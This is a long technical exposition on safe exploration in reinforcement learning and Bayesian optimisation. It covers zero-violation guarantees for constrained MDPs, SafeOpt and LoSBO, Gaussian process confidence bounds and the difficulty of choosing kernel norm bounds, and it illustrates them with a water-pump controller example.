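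Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, do without the simulator. Their agent collects its data by running episodes of T steps in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, where each step has a cost and a reward between 0 and 1. It returns a random mixture of its training policies, as in the alternating run, so the excess of the result is the average excess during training:

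Ĵ − d = (1/K) Σ_k (J_k − d).

If the net violation grows like √K, the excess of the returned policy shrinks like 1/√K. This holds even when episodes below the budget offset those above it, which is a good reason to study the net total. But like the net total, the mixture can meet the budget on average while including policies that exceed it. In the alternating run, the mixture meets the budget exactly, yet half of its episodes follow a policy with an expected cost of 15.

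Let ν be the acceptable loss of reward. If the returned policy may also exceed the budget by ν, then about |S||A|T³/ν² episodes are enough, up to constants and logarithms. That matches the known minimum for learning with no constraint at all. If the returned policy must satisfy Ĵ ≤ d, which the paper calls strict feasibility, the number rises to about

|S||A|T⁵ / (ν²ζ²).

Here ζ is the *Slater constant*, the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the budget.

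The extra factor comes from a safety margin. The learner aims for a smaller budget, d − Δ, so that estimation errors do not push the result above d. It can meet the smaller budget by following the best policy in most episodes and the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of them, which loses at most TΔ/ζ in reward. To keep this loss to ν/2, the learner must set Δ to ζν/(2T), and it then has to estimate costs to within about Δ instead of ν. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so this takes roughly (T/ζ)² times as many episodes. With 100 steps per episode and a safest policy that stays 10 under budget, strict feasibility multiplies the data by about 100. If the safest policy stays only 1 under budget, the factor is about 10,000.

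No method can avoid needing this additional data in the worst case. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári had proved a matching lower bound for learners with a generative model, which also applies to learners without one because a generative model can simulate their episodes. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, so someone has to know before training starts how much slack the constraint leaves.

The strict guarantee does not cover training. The agent subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from its cost estimates, so it treats poorly known actions as having lower costs than the data suggest, and tries them. Liu, Li and Yang begin their paper by noting that unsafe actions can cause accidents during training, but their theorems permit such actions as long as the excess cost roughly averages out.

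### Zero violation in every episode

To satisfy J_k ≤ d from the first episode, an agent needs a policy it can run before it has any data. According to Yu and colleagues, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave the first algorithm that satisfies the constraint from the first episode and still provably approaches the best safe reward. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, well-behaved noise, and an environment that follows the same probabilities in every episode. It also assumes that the agent starts with a policy π_0 whose expected cost d_0 is known to be below d. The margin of π_0 is ξ = d − d_0, which is at most ζ.

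Before each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It averages the costs it has observed for each state, action and time step, and adds an allowance of (1 + T|S|)√(Z/N). N is the number of visits so far (at least 1), and Z = log(16|S|²|A|TK/δ). The term T|S| covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities.
2. It adds an even larger allowance to its reward estimates.
3. It computes the expected cost of π_0 from the raised cost figures. If the answer is at least (d + d_0)/2, it runs π_0 again.
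4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose expected cost under the raised figures is at most d, and runs the one with the highest raised reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the allowances cover every estimation error in all K episodes. In that case, each policy's true cost is at most its raised cost, which is at most d. The raised rewards make the agent explore, because rarely tried actions have the largest allowances and so their estimated rewards are raised the most.

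Suppose an episode on the pump lasts 100 minutes, the cost is the number of minutes with an overload, the budget is 10, and a cautious timetable averages 4. The controller runs the cautious timetable until its raised cost (the estimated cost plus the allowance) falls below 7. It may then try a timetable with an estimate of 6 and an allowance of 3, which total 9, but not one with an estimate of 5 and an allowance of 6, which total 11. The first timetables to qualify differ little from the cautious one. Running them shrinks the allowances, so less cautious timetables qualify later.

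The algorithm's *regret*, the reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy, is at most about (T³/ξ)√(|S|³|A|K), plus terms that hardly grow with K. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. Yu and colleagues later used tighter allowances to reduce the main term to about (T^2.5/ξ)√(|S|²|A|K), while still keeping every executed policy safe.

Both methods become impractical when there are too many states to list. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of D known features of the state and action. The agent adjusts a number λ, the weight it gives to safety relative to reward. Before each episode, it searches for roughly the smallest λ whose policy meets the safety constraint under a pessimistic estimate.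 If even the largest λ fails, the agent runs the known safe policy.

The guarantee again covers every executed policy, at confidence level 1 − δ. The regret is at most about (T⁴/ξ)√(D⁵K) + D³T⁴/ξ², which no longer depends on the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues report that the 1/ξ² term is unavoidable, but whether the 1/ξ factor on the √K term can be avoided is still an open question. A starting policy that only just meets the budget is therefore a poor base for learning. Their search requires a single constraint, and their proof assumes that every episode starts in the same state.

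### When a coin toss makes a policy safe

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend zero violation to agents with several competing objectives. Their agent also needs a known safe policy, but it uses it differently. Before each episode it tosses a biased coin, runs the safe policy with probability ψ and otherwise runs a new candidate. It chooses ψ so that the average of the two costs stays within the budget. If the candidate's cost could be as high as 13, the safe policy costs 4 and the budget is 10, then ψ is 1/3, because

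(2/3) × 13 + (1/3) × 4 = 10.

The theorem guarantees that every executed policy is safe, but it counts the toss as part of the policy. Two episodes in three may therefore follow a candidate that is over budget. In the first episode, the agent has no data, so it assumes that the candidate could incur the maximum cost of 100, which gives ψ = 15/16. That candidate chooses every action uniformly at random. One training run in 16 would therefore begin with a pump controller choosing its settings at random, and this would count as zero violation under the theorem.

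The 2021 algorithm does not have this problem, since the policy it selects for an episode meets the budget without relying on a coin toss. The difference is unimportant for a harm that averages out, but for one like a burst pipe, engineers should check whether the expected cost is still within the budget once the agent has chosen which policy to run.

### Learning without a known safe policy

An agent with no safe policy to start from generally has to accept some violations, and theorems can only limit their total. A second algorithm from Liu and colleagues keeps the net violation below a constant that does not depend on K. The agent needs to know the cost of some safe policy, but not the policy itself. It tightens the budget most at the start and then gradually relaxes it, and the tightening that remains in later episodes offsets the early violations.

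Li and colleagues also bound the gross violation by a constant. Their agent first searches for a strictly safe policy, and every policy it runs after this search is safe in the same sense as before. The constant can still allow a lot of harm, because their theorem guarantees only that the search ends within a number of episodes of order T⁴|S|²|A|/ζ². With 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and ζ = 1, that is 20 million episodes, before constants and logarithms, though the search may finish much sooner.

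The algorithm of Zuo, Wang and He keeps the gross violation constant up to logarithmic factors by adding a safety margin that shrinks as learning proceeds. However, its regret over K episodes grows like K^(5/6) instead of √K, which for a million episodes means 100,000 instead of 1,000. In their simulations, with 20 states and 5 actions, violations stayed near zero while those of two rival methods kept growing. But they had multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so the simulations support the design more than the theorem.

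When a constraint applies to each step, a violation at one step can also be offset by slack at another step in the same episode. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prevent this by summing only the positive excess at each step. They allow violations during exploration and bound their total by about T√(|S||A|K).

### What "zero violation" still permits

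Even the strictest of the four promises holds only with probability 1 − δ, and it sets no limit on the harm if the estimates fail. The probability of failure is easy to reduce because δ appears only inside a logarithm. For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 100,000 episodes, cutting δ from 1% to one in a million widens the 2021 algorithm's allowances by about 15%.

The larger gap is that J_k is still an expected cost, so with a budget of 10 overloaded minutes the controller can have zero violation and still overload the pipes in every episode. A small enough budget would close this gap in principle. By Markov's inequality and the union bound, a budget of ε/K keeps the chance of any violating step across all K episodes to at most ε, if each such step costs at least 1. For 10,000 episodes and ε = 1%, the budget is 0.000001. But the 2021 algorithm visits a given state and action at a given time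 step at most once per episode, so its allowance at each step stays above 1/√K, which is 0.01. Since observed costs cannot be negative, every policy's raised cost would stay above the budget, including that of π_0, and the agent would run π_0 in all 10,000 episodes.

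## How an agent can certify an action it has never tried

The 2021 algorithm in the previous section estimates the cost of each action separately, so even a thousand runs at one pump setting give it no information about the next setting. It can explore only if some violations are allowed. An agent that must avoid every violation can still explore if it knows something about how the results of untried actions relate to those of tried ones. For the simple pump, whose margin f(x) depends only on the setting x, it is enough to know a limit on how fast the margin can change as x changes.

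### Expanding the safe set

Suppose the margin must stay at or above h = 0. The engineers know that it changes by at most L = 2 per unit of setting and that the gauge is off by at most E = 0.1. The controller runs the pump at 30, the top of its safe starting set, and the gauge shows 1.1, so the true margin there is at least 1.0. Moving the setting by a distance s can lower the margin by at most 2s, so every setting within 0.5 of 30 is safe. The controller can now use settings up to 30.5, although no one has run the pump above 30.

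In general, a reading y at setting x certifies another setting x′ if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The proof takes one line:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The controller can then take a reading at 30.5, certify settings a little higher, and repeat. The settings it has certified so far form its *safe set*.

The size of each step depends on the steepest slope the engineers consider possible, not on the actual slope. Suppose the margin falls by only 0.02 per unit, from 1.1 at setting 30 to zero at 85, and every reading happens to be exact. The first step is 0.5 and later ones are shorter, so the controller needs 92 readings to certify setting 60. It never gets past 80, where the margin equals the gauge's possible error.

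*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in an algorithm called LoSBO, whose safety guarantee follows with certainty from the two limits. But many sensors have no known maximum error, and the rule does not average repeated readings to reduce the noise. A statistical model can deal with both problems.

### Gaussian process regression

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every input. It relies on a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is

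k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. After t readings, collected in a list y_t, the estimate μ_t and the uncertainty σ_t are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

Here K_t contains the kernel values between all pairs of tried inputs, k_t(x) contains those between x and each tried input, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, and readings near x generally get the most weight. With ℓ = 2.5, λ = 0.01 and a single reading at setting 30, the uncertainty is 0.10 at 30, 0.80 at 32.5 and almost 1 at 60.

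Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combined this model with the expanding safe set. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, was the origin of a family of methods known as safe Bayesian optimisation. Before each trial it does the following:

1. It computes an interval μ_t(x) ± β_t σ_t(x) for every setting and intersects it with the earlier intervals for that setting, so the bounds never get looser. The lower end is ℓ_t(x).
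2. It certifies every setting x′ for which some setting x in the current safe set satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. Within the enlarged safe set, it looks for settings that might be the best one and settings where a good reading might certify new ones.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval.

The third step matters because the agent may have to try mediocre settings before it can certify a good one. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler method that always tries the most promising certified setting. It sometimes got stuck because it ignored low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set.

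### How wide the intervals must be

The safety of SafeOpt depends on the multiplier β_t. If the model is right, an interval with β = 2 contains the true value at any one setting about 95% of the time. But the algorithm compares the intervals of all settings after every reading, and one that is wrong anywhere can make an unsafe setting look safe. The intervals therefore have to hold for all settings and all times at once:

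P( |f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This requires some limit on how rough f can be. The kernel defines a class of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, which contains all sums of kernel curves with different centres and heights, and the limits of such sums. For a sum f = Σ a_i k(·, x_i), the norm ‖f‖ is given by

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

A single kernel curve of height 1 has norm 1. A feature much narrower than the kernel curve requires large positive and negative curves that mostly cancel, and this makes the norm large. The norm therefore measures roughness relative to the kernel, although it also grows with the overall size of the function. It limits how fast the function can change:

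|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the kernel above, the square root is at most |x − x′|/ℓ, so a norm of at most 5 and a length scale of 2.5 imply a slope of at most 2, the same limit as before. The algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality and so needs no separate slope limit L.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that the intervals hold simultaneously, for a suitable λ slightly above 1, if

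β_t = B + R √( 2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

Each term allows for a different source of error:

- B is an upper bound on ‖f‖. It covers the error that would remain even with perfect readings, because f may bend between the tried settings.
- R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation R.
- γ_t is the most information that t readings could provide about f. It is larger for kernels that let the function vary in many independent ways, which give the noise more ways to mislead.
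- δ is the accepted chance that some interval fails.

The original SafeOpt paper used an older formula with a factor of 300 under the square root. For the pump, with 100 readings and δ = 1%, that formula gives a multiplier above 1,000, so the controller would certify nothing new. The 2017 formula is much tighter, but γ_t is still hard to compute. Fiedler and colleagues therefore recommend a version based on a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

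β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The determinant depends only on the kernel and the settings the controller has tried, so a program can calculate it directly. For n readings at a single setting, it is 1 + n/λ.

The next table applies this version to the pump, with B = 5, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 1%. All readings are at setting 30 and average 1.1. The last column uses SafeOpt's rule with L = 2.

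| Readings at 30 | β | Half-width βσ | Lower bound at 30 | Distance certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

The controller needs about 100 readings to certify what the simple rule certified with one. But it no longer needs a maximum gauge error, and more readings can take it beyond 0.5.

With β = 2, a single reading would certify a distance of 0.45, which is why engineers are tempted to use a small constant. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee, though the robots may still behave cautiously.

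To measure the effect of this shortcut, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. With β = 2, the true function left its band at one or more inputs in 27% of the data sets on average, though the share varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function. It chose an unsafe input in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none when β came from the formula above with the true norm and δ = 1%.

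### Why valid intervals keep every choice safe

Suppose all the intervals hold. SafeOpt chooses only settings in its safe set. A setting x′ in that set either belongs to the safe starting set, and is safe by assumption, or the algorithm certified it from some other setting x. In the second case,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ ℓ_t(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The first inequality is the slope limit, the second holds because f(x) lies inside its interval, and the third is the test for certification. Every choice is therefore safe if all the intervals hold. They all hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of even one unsafe choice in the whole run is at most δ.

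The proof does not depend on how the algorithm picks among certified settings, so designers can change the selection rule as long as the intervals remain valid. They can also drop the slope limit and certify x′ directly when its own lower bound ℓ_t(x′) is at least h. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for example, uses this test but obtains its lower bounds differently.

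### Two meanings of 99%

In this theorem, as in the rover theorem, f is a fixed function and only the noise is random. The limit δ applies to every pump that satisfies the premises, including those with awkward margin curves. Statisticians call this the *frequentist* reading.

Under the *Bayesian* reading, f itself is random, drawn from the Gaussian process before the tuning starts. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived intervals for both cases. The Bayesian derivation is short. Given the data, f(x) follows a bell curve with mean μ_t(x) and standard deviation σ_t(x), so an interval with multiplier β fails with probability at most e^(−β²/2). If there are M settings, it is enough to allow each one a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²M) at time t. By the union bound, these allowances add up to δ over all settings and times, because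 the sum of 1/t² is π²/6. The multiplier is then

β_t = √( 2 ln(M π² t² / (6δ)) ).

For a pump with 1,001 settings and δ = 1%, this is about 6.5 at the 100th step. The formula needs no bound on the norm, but the prior must be right.

The resulting 99% is an average over both pumps and noise, so the method could still fail every time on a few pumps. The average has a practical meaning if the prior describes a real population, such as all the pumps a factory makes.

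Neither guarantee includes the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn from a Gaussian process almost surely has infinite norm, so it violates the frequentist premise for every finite B. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) stresses that the Bayesian premise admits a far larger space of functions. But a survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), recommends non-Bayesian bounds where a controller needs robust safety guarantees. That seems right for a single waterworks if someone can justify a value of B.

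### The best setting within reach

A safe agent is not guaranteed to find the best setting overall. Suppose the pipes resonate between settings 46 and 48, where the margin drops below zero, but every setting from 48 to 80 is safe. The controller could switch directly from 45 to 60 without harm. But with a slope limit of 2, it would need a margin of at least 30 at 45 to certify 60. It will therefore stay below the resonance indefinitely, even though the pump could safely move much more water.

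Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with what any agent with the same knowledge could achieve. Suppose an agent can learn f only to within an error ε. From a set S of safe settings, it can certify x′ only if some x in S satisfies

f(x) − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

Starting from the safe starting set and applying this test until nothing new qualifies gives the *reachable set*. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt makes only safe choices and eventually identifies a setting whose value is within ε of the best one in the reachable set. In the notation used here, this takes at most the first number of trials t for which

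t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C(n + 1)/ε²,

where n is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect knowledge of f on the safe set and C depends on the noise variance. Halving ε therefore multiplies the required number of trials by at least four.

The original SafeOpt maximises the same function that it must keep above the limit. That suits one of the paper's examples, spinal cord stimulation, where a weak muscle response is both a poor result and a sign of a harmful electrode configuration. On recorded data from rats, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and very rarely chose a configuration below the limit, while a standard method without the safety test quickly chose one. The pump needs one of the later versions, which model reward and safety as separate functions, because a higher setting increases its flow but eventually leaves no margin.

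### The premises

The frequentist guarantee depends on six premises:

- *Safe starting set.* Someone must know at least one safe setting before learning begins. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, extend the method to systems with random motion and still need one control that is known to be safe.
- *Noise bound.* The errors must average zero, whatever has happened before, and R must be large enough to describe their spread. LoSBO instead needs a maximum error E. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) develops intervals for other kinds of noise.
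- *Function class.* The margin curve must belong to the class that the kernel defines, with a length scale that the engineers fix in advance.
- *Norm bound.* B must be at least ‖f‖, because a value that is too small can let the agent certify unsafe settings. If the algorithm also uses a slope limit L, that must be valid too. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.
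- *Fixed function.* The margin at each setting must stay the same throughout, so that old readings remain valid. Time-varying versions model the change or discard old data.
- *Harmless measurement.* Taking a reading at a safe setting must do no damage and must not affect what happens at the next setting. SafeOpt assumes that choices cause no change of state. Brogat-Motte and colleagues, whose systems do have a state, require a known control that probably brings the system to a region from which it can restart.

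## When the assumed model is wrong

The function class and the norm bound are the hardest to check of the six premises behind SafeOpt's guarantee. Engineers must choose a kernel, a length scale and a bound B before the controller takes its first reading. If they choose badly, the proof does not apply, but the algorithm still labels settings as safe.

### What a wrong norm bound does

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, using 100 random curves with a norm of exactly 10. They set a safety limit for each curve that made some inputs safe and others unsafe. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per curve, with 20 trials per run and fresh noise each time. Every version had a valid slope limit, and δ, the accepted chance of any unsafe choice in a run, was 1%.

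| Version | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

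Performance is the height of the chosen input above the safety limit, as a share of the greatest height possible.

The theorem's 1% limit applies to each curve separately, so an average below 1% is not enough to meet it. With a norm bound of 2.5, the risk averaged 0.859% across curves, but on the worst curve it was more than 13 times the target. The owner of one waterworks has only one curve and cannot know in advance whether its risk exceeds the target.

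With the correct bound, the algorithm made no unsafe choice in a million runs, although the theorem would have allowed about 10,000 unsafe runs. The bound was so conservative that the algorithm could not start exploring in almost a third of the runs.

### Why padding the bound is costly

An engineer who does not know the norm might choose a very large B, but a larger B reduces how far the controller can certify beyond the settings it has measured. In the pump example, ten readings at setting 30 let the controller certify settings up to 0.41 higher if B is 5, 0.33 higher if B is 10, and 0.17 higher if B is 20. After a single reading with B = 10, the interval for the margin at setting 30 runs from −0.28 to 2.45, so the controller cannot even confirm that setting 30 is safe.

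Padding shortens the distance even more in algorithms that derive the slope limit from the norm. With a length scale of 2.5, B = 20 implies a slope limit of 8 instead of 2, which cuts the distance from 0.17 to 0.04. Extra readings can make up for some of this loss, but trials on real machines are expensive, which is why Fiedler and colleagues allowed only 20 per run.

It is also hard to say what counts as a large B. For kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs, the squared norm adds up the strength of each frequency in the curve, weighting high frequencies much more. An engineer may know how fast pressure can change, but probably not how strong each frequency is in a curve that nobody has measured. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed this and several other expressions for the norm, and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound, except in trivial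 cases.

The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of some simple curves under three kernels of increasing smoothness. The same sine wave has a norm of 4.5 under the least smooth kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest.

Recent methods still take the bound as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* assumes the norm is known, and Vignola and colleagues assume a known bound for each component of an unknown system's dynamics.

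### When the kernel is wrong

A bound that is correct for one kernel can be far too small for another. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues used Matérn kernels, a common family for rougher curves, and gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long. It made unsafe choices in 12.57% of runs, even though the bound B equaled the true norm under the right length scale. For the Matérn kernel they used elsewhere in the paper, making the length scale four times longer can multiply a curve's norm by up to eight, so a bound of 10 might need to be 80.

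The type of kernel mattered less. Performance hardly changed when the curves came from a Matérn kernel and the algorithm used the smoother bell-shaped kernel with the right length scale.

With the bell-shaped kernel from the pump example, a length scale that is too long can leave no valid bound at all. Suppose a resonance adds a bell-shaped dip to the margin curve, with depth A and standard deviation w. If w is greater than ℓ/√2, the norm of the dip is given by

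‖dip‖² = A²w² / (ℓ√(2w² − ℓ²)).

If a dip's standard deviation w is ℓ/√2 or less, which is about 1.77 for ℓ = 2.5, its norm is infinite. For example, a dip centred on setting 47 with a depth of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1 could push the margin below zero between about 46 and 48. Its norm is infinite, so no value of B would be large enough. If the controller chooses from a finite list of settings, the norm on that list is finite, but it grows without limit as the list gets finer.

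*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when the kernel is not expressive enough, its guarantee holds only for the best approximation of the system within the function class. For the pump, that approximation might smooth away the resonance, and the real pipe could still burst.

Many engineers let software refit the length scale as readings come in. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that this often works well for ordinary optimisation, but the fitted values can contradict what engineers know about the system. Refitting would not help with the resonance, because readings from the smooth part of the curve would favour a long length scale, which is the dangerous error here.

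### Separating safety from the statistical model

LoSBO, in the last row of the table, does not use the norm. It certifies settings by the rule from the previous section, using only the readings, a slope limit L and a maximum gauge error E. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try next. A wrong kernel or a poorly chosen β can therefore waste trials, but it cannot add an unsafe setting to the safe set. Engineers can even adjust β during a run.

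The resonance dip adds at most 0.76 to the slope of the curve. If the rest of the curve is gentle, a slope limit of 2 is still valid, even though no norm bound is.

However, LoSBO has no guarantee of finding the best setting within reach. SafeOpt's proof relies on using the same intervals to choose trials and to enlarge the safe set, which LoSBO does not do. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw no such cases in their experiments.

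Those experiments were also favourable to LoSBO. The slope limit was 1.1 times the steepest slope of the true curve, which an engineer would not know in practice. The starting points were chosen to have a margin of at least E, which made it easier for LoSBO to start. None of the reported tests used a slope limit that was too low. Such a limit would break LoSBO's guarantee, just as a norm bound that is too low breaks SafeOpt's.

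Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope limit and the maximum noise are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that an overly cautious slope limit also holds back exploration. They defend its use by arguing that engineers can interpret a slope and relate it to what they know about a system's sensitivity. That seems a real advantage for a pump, where the physics of pressure and flow might support a figure for L, but the figure could still be wrong.

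### Estimating the norm from data

Instead of replacing the norm bound B, one can try to learn it, but data naturally provide a lower bound on the true curve's norm. Given a set of exact readings, a computer can calculate the smallest norm of any curve in the class that passes through them. The true curve passes through the same readings, so its norm is at least that large. Exact readings can therefore prove that B is too small, but in general no finite number of them can prove that it is large enough.

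In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate random curves that fit the readings to within the noise, average the curves' norms, and add an allowance for the limited number of curves. With high probability, the result is an upper bound on the true norm if the true norm is no greater than the average norm of all the random curves the program could generate. They acknowledge that some functions violate this assumption, especially very rough ones with few readings. They did not prove that the whole algorithm is safe, leaving that to later work.

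The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues provides that proof. Before each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random curves that fit the data. It may discard nearly 80 of the curves with the largest norms, and takes the largest remaining norm as B. With the settings in their experiments, B is large enough with probability 90%, and the intervals hold with probability 99% if it is. The chance of a completely safe run is then at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This figure itself has 99% confidence, because the random curves might be an unlucky sample.

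The proof also requires a new assumption that the norm of the true curve and the norms of the random curves are independent draws from the same distribution. For the pump, this means that the norms of real margin curves vary like those of the program's curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution of real curves and that they are in effect imposing a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which curves are likely. They argue that a fixed norm bound also imposes prior knowledge, and that their method can at least adjust its bound as data come in.

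In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in two cases, well within the permitted rate. But those functions, like the random curves, were sums of kernel curves with random centres and heights, so the test provides little evidence about real machines. The algorithm also tuned a real balancing pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. This is encouraging, but one successful run cannot confirm a figure of 89%.

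Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without random curves. They take exact readings on finer and finer grids, calculate the smallest norm consistent with each grid's readings, and extrapolate to the limit using a theorem about how fast these norms converge. For the sine wave with a true norm of 64.69, their two algorithms returned 64.73 and 65.03. The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound, but its result can be slightly too low. For the same sine wave under the least smooth kernel, it returned 4.49873 when the true norm was 4.49880. Wenzel and colleagues call the method partly heuristic because the theorem describes the limit and any real grid is finite.

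The method requires noise-free readings from across the whole domain, so every setting must be safe to try. It also does not cover the bell-shaped kernel. It suits a function that a computer can evaluate anywhere, such as a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. Wenzel and colleagues tested it on a controller for a chemical reactor, and the error bound held at all 10,000 grid points. An unexplored pump does not meet these conditions, because readings from across the whole domain would include settings that might burst a pipe.

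### The case for a fixed β

Practitioners can object that the theory asks for too much, since versions of SafeOpt with β fixed at 2, 3 or 4 have successfully tuned quadrotors and other robots. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed β can be a useful rule of thumb, but they call the result *cautious* optimisation and argue that it solves a different problem. SafeOpt is meant for *hard safety*, where the agent must avoid every violation with high probability, starting from the first trial. If engineers find a good β by trial and error, the failed trials are part of learning and may already have done the damage. If they copy it from earlier projects, they have no guarantee for the new system.

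Successful demonstrations are also weaker evidence of safety than they may appear. If 3.95% of runs are unsafe, as in the first row of the table, 30 independent demonstrations still have about a 30% chance of all being safe. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs are unsafe would take about 300 runs without a violation, and those runs would have to resemble the new application.

Cautious optimisation is often good enough. A laboratory robot that falls over may only need to be picked up, and its owners may accept a few falls in return for faster learning. The argument for a fixed β is much weaker for a pump that supplies a hospital.

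### What safe data cannot test

The agent uses norm bounds, length scales and slope limits to predict what happens outside its safe set, but it can only collect data inside that set. Fiedler and colleagues point out this problem for slope limits, since methods that estimate one from data need readings that must already be safe.

The argument does not depend on the algorithm. Suppose a controller has taken all its readings in a safe set S and is considering a setting x′ outside it. Let f₁ and f₂ be two margin curves that agree everywhere in S. Under f₁ the setting x′ is safe, while f₂ falls steeply just outside S and makes x′ unsafe. The readings follow the same distribution under both curves, so for any rule that decides from the readings whether to certify x′,

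P(certify x′ under f₁) = P(certify x′ under f₂).

A rule that certifies x′ 90% of the time when it is safe therefore also certifies it 90% of the time when it is unsafe. To avoid this, the engineers need a premise that rules out f₂, such as a slope limit. But any test of that premise on data from S would give the same results under both curves, so they could not use it to determine which one they have. As Vignola and colleagues put it, no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) likewise states that estimating how data affect a model's worst-case error is impossible in general, and assumes a known norm bound to make it possible.

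In practice, the two curves do not have to agree exactly. At setting 43, the resonance lowers the margin by only about 0.0004. With a gauge noise of 0.1, the controller would need more than 50,000 readings there to reduce the noise in their average to the size of the effect. It would also need the value of the margin without the resonance for comparison.

The curve may also be rougher outside the safe set than inside it. Tokmak and colleagues expect the roughest behaviour in unsafe areas. In their example, a system's distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. If a is 0.9999, the distance shrinks to almost nothing over 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Data from the stable side would make the system look much smoother than it is. Tokmak and colleagues therefore estimate separate norms for small regions around the trials, since an agent does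 not need to know how rough the curve is in places it will never go. This helps deep inside the safe set, but a region that extends past the edge still includes untested points.

Safe data can still refute an assumption that already fails inside the safe set. Suppose the engineers assume a slope of at most 2, but the margin actually falls by 3 per unit from setting 30 onwards, starting at 1.0. If the controller moves straight to 30.5, the margin there is −0.5. If it moves by only 0.1 and takes enough readings to average out the noise, it finds that the margin has fallen by 0.3, more than the 0.2 the assumption allows, while 0.7 is still left. Small steps therefore protect against a slope that is steadily too steep, but not against a sudden drop.

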